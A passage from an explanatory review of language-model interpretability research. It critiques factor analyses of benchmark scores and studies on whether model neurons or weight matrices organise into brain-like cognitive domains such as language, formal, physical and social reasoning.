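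Some factor names also rest on weak evidence. The highest loading on the factor named "social and ethical judgement" is 0.38, for a test that involves recognising toxic comments, so the factor accounts for 0.38², or 14%, of the variance in that test. The next highest positive loading, 0.33, is for MMLU, a general knowledge test.

In Kearns's preferred version of the analysis, one large factor loads most strongly on counting objects, reading the penguin table, understanding dates, evaluating Boolean expressions and recommending movies. These tasks belong to four of RepCore's five abilities. Another large factor combines sarcasm and humour with causal judgement. Only the third, which involves keeping track of events or objects over several steps, falls mainly within one ability, the spatial or temporal one. The three factors become prominent at successively larger model sizes, so they also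 differ in difficulty.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also found that models' scores on two benchmarks are only slightly more correlated when both benchmarks belong to the same category, such as mathematics. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories.

### Why the number of factors varies

The choice of tasks limits how many factors a study can find. Ten benchmarks have only 45 pairwise correlations, but an eight-factor model has 52 independent loadings, even after allowing for rotation, so Haznitrama and colleagues could not have identified eight factors from their data. Two specialised abilities can also appear as one factor if no task requires one without the other.

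Tasks look more alike when the sample includes both very weak and very strong models. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to the task, and each specific skill has variance 1. If general ability has variance 3 across the models, scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 3/4, or 0.75. If the study includes only models of similar strength, so that the variance of general ability falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, and the specific skills are easier to find even though they have not changed.

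Factors can also reflect who developed the models in the sample. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension approximates scores on 39 benchmarks well. It calls the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", apparently after Anthropic's Claude models. A pattern typical of one developer's models may reflect training choices rather than a general division of abilities.

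The studies also used different rules for deciding how many factors to keep:

| Study | Models | Tasks | Rule | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% variance threshold | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |

Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the factor explains more variance than one average task. The rule is lenient for small samples. If 60 models had unrelated scores on 44 tasks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance. Parallel analysis instead generates random data with the same numbers of models and tasks, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. Applying it to the 60 × 44 matrix would show how many of the eight factors are larger than chance would produce.

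Parallel analysis also depends on the sample size. The eigenvalues of random data get closer to 1 as the number of models grows, so Kearns could detect much smaller factors than Haznitrama and colleagues. But many models on public leaderboards are variants of one another. In a study that Kearns reviews, Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models from an earlier version of the same leaderboard to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. If near-copies count as separate models, a small factor that appears to be based on thousands of models may describe just one family of related models.

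The scale of the scores also affects the result. Accuracy levels off near the guessing rate and near 100%, so the same gain in ability can produce different gains in accuracy. Kearns transformed the scores to correct for this and added model size to the analysis. The largest factor's share of the shared variance then fell from 72% to 41%, and the next two factors held 36% and 14%.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size and disappeared once the analysis included size explicitly. But transforming the scores without adding size gave almost the same division (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to have split the dominant factor. All three resulting factors still correlate with model size, so the analysis does not separate size from ability as cleanly as Kearns suggests.

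### Rotating the factors

Even when two researchers agree on the number of factors, they can name different skills from the same data. Multiply the loadings L by any rotation matrix T. Since TTᵀ is the identity matrix,

(LT)(LT)ᵀ = LTTᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ.

Suppose a study has two algebra tests and two proof tests. The table shows their loadings on two factors before and after a rotation of 45 degrees. The new loadings predict exactly the same correlations as the old ones, so both sets fit the data equally well on any measure.

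| Test | Factor A before | Factor B before | Factor A after | Factor B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Algebra 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Proof 1 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Proof 2 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

A reader would see a general mathematical ability and a contrast between algebra and proof before the rotation, and separate algebra and proof skills after it. Both versions predict a correlation of 0.65 between tests of the same kind and 0.33 between tests of different kinds.

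*From Benchmarks to Skills* uses varimax rotation, which makes factors easier to name by favoring a few large loadings. This also tends to divide a general ability among several more specific factors, so the lack of a dominant factor in the paper's list is not evidence against a general ability. But rotation doesn't change the number of factors, so it cannot explain the whole disagreement with Haznitrama and colleagues.

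*From Benchmarks to Skills* states that the loadings are fixed only up to rotation and does not present eight as the uniquely correct number of skills. It calls the eight skills stable because removing 30% of the models changed the solution by less than 14 degrees, and removing one task changed it by at most 2.4 degrees. But the comparison first rotates each new solution to match the original, and the reported angles measure the distance between whole subspaces. The tests therefore show that the eight-dimensional space is stable, but they don't show whether the eight named axes are stable.

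Outside evidence could in principle favour one rotation over another. *From Benchmarks to Skills* compared its skill scores with human preferences in Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. For 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86, so this comparison does not particularly support the eight skills or their names.

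Factor analysis could still help test whether skills found inside a model match differences between models, because RepCore and Kearns cover many of the same subtasks. For each model, a researcher could average the RepCore component scores within each subtask and compare those averages with the subtask's factor loadings. The comparison should allow both sets of axes to rotate.

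## Human cognitive domains and the organisation of neurons

The RepCore researchers defined their five ability groups for a single benchmark. Psychology and neuroscience offer divisions with more evidence behind them, such as the separation in the human brain between language and reasoning about other minds. Two studies tested whether the parts of a language model fall into groups that match such divisions, and reached opposite conclusions. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found agreement close to chance, with an ARI between −0.05 and 0.08. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) recovered four cognitive domains with an ARI of 0.78.

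### Neurons as an orthogonal basis

Every transformer layer contains a network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each number separately, and shortens the result to the original length. The positions in the expanded list are the layer's neurons. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each.

Neuron *i* corresponds to the vector with 1 in position *i* and 0 elsewhere. The inner product of any two different neurons' vectors is 0, so the neurons form an orthogonal basis of the expanded space. Rotating the list before applying the function and rotating it back afterwards would change the model's output, because the function acts on each number separately. The architecture therefore fixes this basis, whereas the principal components depend on the texts and on the rule for choosing axes.

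A single neuron rarely corresponds to a skill, but researchers can identify which neurons matter for each task and check whether related tasks share them. If two tasks used entirely different neurons, the two sets would span perpendicular subspaces of the expanded space. Their contributions to the main activations, which AutoSkill analyses, may not be perpendicular. The main activation has 8,192 numbers in Llama-3.1-70B, so the directions that 28,672 neurons add to it cannot all be perpendicular.

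### From cognitive skills to weight matrices

Bhandari and colleagues worked with larger units than neurons. Their modules are whole weight matrices, seven per layer: four in the attention mechanism and three in the MLP. They studied Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, three closely related models with about 7 billion parameters, as follows:

1. List 53 skills from the cognitive science literature under four functions: memory (which here includes attention and processing speed), executive function, language and communication, and social cognition.
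2. Take up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and have GPT-3.5 select the skills each question requires. The number of questions that require a skill is its link to the dataset.
3. Prune the model separately for each dataset, removing the weights that seem to matter least for its prediction error there.
4. Score each module's importance for the dataset as (1 − |change in accuracy|) × (share of the module's weights that survive).
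5. For each skill and module, multiply the two links for every dataset and add up the products. This gives each skill a profile across all modules.
6. Connect every two skills by the inner product of their profiles, thin out the resulting network, and divide it into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with stronger connections inside than outside.

The communities did not match the four functions for any of the three models, at any level of pruning, or with either pruning strategy. Two other measures of agreement were also low. Bhandari and colleagues compare the result to the brains of birds and small mammals, which they describe as having specialised parts that depend heavily on one another. They contrast this with the human brain, where functions are more strongly localised.

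The result is weaker evidence against a match than it may seem, because step 5 can hide one. Suppose a set of social stories has 60 questions that require reasoning and 80 that require theory of mind, while a mathematics set has 100 that require reasoning and none that require theory of mind. Module 1 keeps 80% of its weights for the stories and 70% for mathematics, and module 2 does the reverse. If pruning leaves accuracy unchanged, the profiles are:

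| Skill | Module 1 | Module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 60 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.7 = 118 | 60 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.8 = 122 |
| Theory of mind | 80 × 0.8 = 64 | 80 × 0.7 = 56 |

The cosine between the two profiles is 0.997, although the stories and the mathematics depend on different modules. Every module keeps most of its weights for every dataset, and this shared part is much larger than the differences. The inner product also grows with the number of questions, so a frequent skill such as reasoning has strong connections to nearly everything.

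The accuracy factor in step 4 adds another distortion. If a model can only guess the answers in a dataset, pruning barely changes its accuracy, so the dataset gets nearly full weight. Datasets the model cannot answer may therefore count more than ones it can. Some of the 53 skills also make little sense for written questions, including echoic memory (the brief retention of sounds) and auditory processing speed.

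### Fine-tuning the matching modules

Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the modules into communities by the skills they were linked to, and these communities did differ significantly in their mix of skills. If a community specialised in its skills, training only its modules on datasets that require those skills should work better than training other modules.

Training only the modules in the relevant skill community changed the weights more than training an equal number of random modules, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the modules gave the highest accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is distributed and that skill communities are a poor guide to which modules to fine-tune.

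However, each random module was a matrix of the same type as the community module it replaced, taken from only one or two layers away. Neighbouring layers often have similar functions, so the comparison shows that the exact layer hardly matters, but it cannot rule out specialisation that extends over several layers. Modules from distant layers would make a stronger control.

### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

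Han and colleagues began with tasks instead of skill labels. They chose 46 and assigned each to one of four domains, based on networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks): arithmetic, logic, and code or algorithms. In the brain, they link this domain to the multiple demand network, which responds to demanding tasks.
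- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether an object floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as what a person feels, wants or believes.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", and "The key on the table" requires "is". The researchers kept only pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly, and only tasks where it did so at least 60% of the time.

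They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the choice between the two answers. The direct method would replace one neuron's value with its value from the other prompt, run the model again and repeat this for more than a million neurons. Attribution patching approximates all these effects at once:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ,

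where zᵢ is the neuron's value just before the answer and L measures the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative. The derivative is the rate at which this preference changes with the neuron's value. Three invented neurons show how the formula works:

| Neuron | Value for "keys" | Value for "key" | Derivative | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
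| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neuron A both detects the plural and affects the verb. Neuron B detects the plural but does not affect the answer. Neuron C strongly affects the answer but has the same value in both prompts, so it scores 0 even if the model could not process the sentence without it. Minimal pairs therefore exclude any processing that both versions share. This makes the method precise, but it could miss general mechanisms used in all four domains.

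### Overlap and clusters

For each task, Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

In the smallest model, Mistral-Small-24B, each set has 1,311 neurons. Two tasks with an overlap of 12.9% share about 300 neurons, and two with an overlap of 3.0% share about 76. Two random sets would share only one or two. The domains are therefore clearly distinct, but tasks from different domains still share far more neurons than they would by chance.

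The separation also weakens beyond the top-scoring neurons. Among the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, compared with about 2.6% for random sets of that size. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets necessarily overlap more, but this explains only a small part of the 10.2%. Specialisation is concentrated in a small group of neurons, and several domains share much of the remaining processing.

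To test the domains, the researchers clustered the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, and divided them into four groups. These groups matched the four domains with an ARI of 0.78. Because the researchers set the number of groups in advance, the result shows that the four domains are a good way to divide these tasks into four, but not whether three or seven groups would describe the neurons better.

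### Ablation across tasks

In the ablation experiments, Han and colleagues replaced the values of one task's top neurons while the model performed another task. The replacement values came from the alternative version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
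|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two kinds of ablation was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), so the causal evidence for that domain is weak.

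The size of the losses also depends on how the researchers replaced the neurons' values. Values from the alternative prompt carry information that favours the wrong answer, so inserting them does more than remove the neurons' contribution. When they set the same neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy within domains fell by only 1.5 points for social reasoning and 8.5 for language. Replacing the values with averages caused similarly small losses. The losses were still larger within domains than across them, which supports the main conclusion, but the model can do most of these tasks without the selected neurons.

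### Shared vocabulary and the comparison with GPT-2

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so the clusters could reflect what the prompts are about instead of how the model solves them. Han and colleagues checked this by clustering the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four representations of the text:

| Basis for clustering | ARI with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
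| SBERT sentence embeddings | 0.39 |
| GloVe word embeddings | 0.36 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input embeddings | 0.04 |

They also compared pairs of tasks with equally similar prompts. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons, but the gap was only 0.14 standard deviations when SBERT was used to measure similarity. Without this control, the gap was at least 0.68 in each of the six models. Similar meaning therefore seems to account for much of the overlap. However, the control may also remove some genuine specialisation, because some of that similarity is part of what defines a domain. Questions about floating, for example, are bound to mention liquids.

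Besides prompt similarity, shared templates and similar answers could confound the clusters. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a third case. Three social tasks also use two solved examples, so if the template strongly affected the clusters, those three should share unusually many neurons with the physical tasks. The controls also don't account for the answers. Arithmetic tasks all end in numbers, so some of their shared neurons may help to write numbers. Similar answers are less likely to explain the physical domain, where the answers range from "floats" to "reflects".

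Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million parameters. The model answered both versions of a pair correctly 77% of the time in the language tasks but only 3% to 9% of the time in the three reasoning domains, where chance is 25%. It usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. If the prompts alone produced the four domains, all four should have appeared in GPT-2 as well.

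This is good evidence that the datasets and method alone do not produce the pattern. It is less clear that the pattern depends on ability at the tasks, because GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and was not trained to follow instructions. Among the six large models, the separation between domains did not grow with size. OLMo-2-32B passed the accuracy threshold on the fewest tasks, 35, yet had the highest ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap, 5.9. Repeating the analysis on one model at different points in its training would show whether the domains separate as it learns to solve the tasks.

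### What a match with the brain would mean

Han and colleagues treat language models as a second kind of intelligent system and compare the shared organisation to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats. Some neuroscientists have explained specialisation in the brain by the energy it saves, but nothing in a language model's training rewards using fewer neurons. The researchers suggest that specialisation instead prevents interference. The end of a detective novel may require logic, an understanding of motives and a sense of how bullets travel at once.

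The comparison with wings has a weakness, because birds and bats evolved wings independently, while language models learn from text that people wrote. People often write about arithmetic, social life and physical objects in different kinds of text, so a model could pick up these divisions from its training data even if they had no general advantage.

The match with brain networks is also partly an assumption. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested in brain scans, so they assigned them to domains based on earlier research on each network. The multiple demand network is a particular problem because in people it responds to difficult tasks of many kinds, while the language model neurons for formal reasoning had little effect on physical and social tasks. These neurons look more like neurons for a subject area than a counterpart of the human network. Comparing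 easy and hard questions in every domain would test this directly.

### Studies with brain-style localisers

Earlier researchers borrowed a method from neuroscience called a functional localiser. It compares a condition that requires an ability with a similar one that does not, and selects the units that respond more strongly to the first. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared models' responses to 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. Their units were the coordinates of the main activation after each layer, not MLP neurons.

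In all ten models tested, setting the most language-selective 0.125% of units to zero caused large losses on three language benchmarks, while removing random units had little effect. The same approach worked less well for other domains. Contrasting hard with easy arithmetic identified units specialised for demanding tasks in only three models. Contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about misleading photographs identified units specialised for theory of mind in four. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, and AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that specialisation might emerge in larger ones.

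Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested models with up to 90 billion parameters, including four of the six that Han's team later used. Removing the units most active for mathematics or theory of mind did no more damage than removing control units. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did significantly more damage. Removing the units chosen for mathematics even impaired theory of mind more than removing those chosen for theory of mind. Since these results come from some of the same models, model size cannot explain why Han's team found separate domains and the localiser did not.

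The selection method may explain it. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue that a few outlier units have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation tends to pick these units, and setting them to zero can damage a model regardless of the task. If some outliers have large negative values, they could also be among the "least active" units in Jamaa's study. Attribution patching is less prone to this problem because a unit must also affect the answer to be selected.

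The two approaches also seem to identify different things as language. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units cannot perform any task presented in words, but removing Han's language neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by less than half a point. The localiser selects units that respond to meaningful sentences in general, while the minimal pairs select neurons that determine the choice between two words, such as "is" and "are".

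A newer study, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), applied localisers for language, demanding tasks and theory of mind to Topo-Omni, a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of brain tissue. It found selective units for all three, but selectivity was much stronger for language (1.39 standard deviations) than for demanding tasks (0.54) or theory of mind (0.15). Han and colleagues note that the study did not test whether these groups of units overlap or whether the model needs them.

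### Why the two studies disagree

The two main studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Bhandari and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three, about 7 billion parameters | Six, 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Unit | Weight matrix | MLP neuron |
| Items grouped | 53 skills | 46 tasks |
| Source of skill or domain labels | GPT-3.5 labels each question | Researchers assign each task |
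| Measure of importance | Estimated effect of pruning on prediction error | Estimated effect on the choice between two answers |
| ARI | −0.05 to 0.08 | 0.78 |

The two studies could reach opposite results even on the same model, because one scores individual neurons and the other scores entire weight matrices. Han's team found neurons for all four domains in the same middle and late layers, but the domains shared few neurons. In Mistral-Small-24B, the top neurons for a task average about 33 of the 32,768 in each layer, so they would barely affect a score for an entire weight matrix. Adding up the neurons' attributions within each layer and clustering the tasks again would test this explanation, but neither study did this.

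Hanna and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing circuits. A circuit is the smallest set of connections that lets a model perform a task when everything outside it carries misleading values. These connections run between attention heads and whole MLPs, so circuits are coarser than neurons. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and five tested its use, such as keeping track of objects. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the median overlap was 15% between two form circuits, 11% between two use circuits, and 11% between a form circuit and a use circuit. Clustering did not recover the two categories.

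A second measure gave a different result. Circuits for form performed other form tasks better than tasks of use, and the reverse was true of circuits for use. Two circuits can therefore have similar functions without sharing many connections. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a later review, calls the separation at this level partial.

The measure of importance probably matters as well. Pruning preserves whatever a model needs to predict the answer, including the components that process the question, whereas comparing minimal pairs cancels out most of those components' effects. Han's three ways of replacing neuron values gave similar patterns, but all of them used neurons that attribution patching had already selected. Selecting neurons by their effect on the total prediction error would show how much of the separation depends on the contrast between minimal pairs.

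The two teams also compared their models with different human categories, and only language and social cognition appear in both sets. Bhandari's memory function includes attention and working memory. Neuroscientists associate both with the multiple demand network, which they also associate with cognitive control, a part of executive function. A model organised like the brain might therefore merge memory with executive function. But if the communities had merged these two functions and matched everything else, the ARI would still have been 0.59. The choice of categories cannot explain a value near 0 unless GPT-3.5's labels were also poor or the method blurred the skills together.

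Model ability is the only one of these explanations that either team tested directly. The test was a comparison with GPT-2, which also differs in size and training. The unit and the measure of importance seem more likely causes. Bhandari's method could easily miss domains that exist, so Han's result is better evidence on whether broad domains have distinct neurons.

### Finer skills inside broad domains

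Neurons could divide by the four broad domains even if they do not divide by human skill categories within each one. For example, all 20 formal tasks could use different neurons from the social tasks even if the neurons for mathematics did not divide into algebra and geometry. The studies by Goudarzi's team offer some support for this, since mathematical solutions clustered more by method than by subject. Han's results do not conflict with it, because the 46 tasks include no comparison between school subjects within mathematics.

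Han's team did find finer groups within the domains that also match human task types. Arithmetic problems in different formats used many of the same neurons, as did different kinds of grammatical problem. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied a localiser to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and similarly found that different types of agreement, such as between subject and verb, rely on shared units. Removing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy by about 21% in Gemma and 13% in Mistral, with smaller effects in the other models.

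Five of Han's eight language tasks involve agreement, and a sixth requires the singular or plural of an invented noun. The overlap among the eight tasks may therefore reflect neurons for agreement rather than a single network for language. The tasks on grammatical form in Hanna's study were more varied, and their circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another than with those for the other tasks.

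Some finer-grained skills may also span more than one domain. Working out what a speaker means but does not say could count as either language or social reasoning. In people, it seems to draw on the theory of mind network, and *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models also integrate language and social reasoning.

Han's arithmetic tasks could directly test how skills are organised within a domain. Eight of them combine two kinds of operation (addition and subtraction, or multiplication and division), two lengths (two or three numbers) and two formats (symbols or words). If neurons are organised by operation, "132 − 129" should share more neurons with the same kind of problem in words than with a division in symbols. If they are organised by format, it should share more with the division. The same prompts could also test AutoSkill's directions, by measuring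 whether changing the operation, length or format moves a problem furthest along each principal component.
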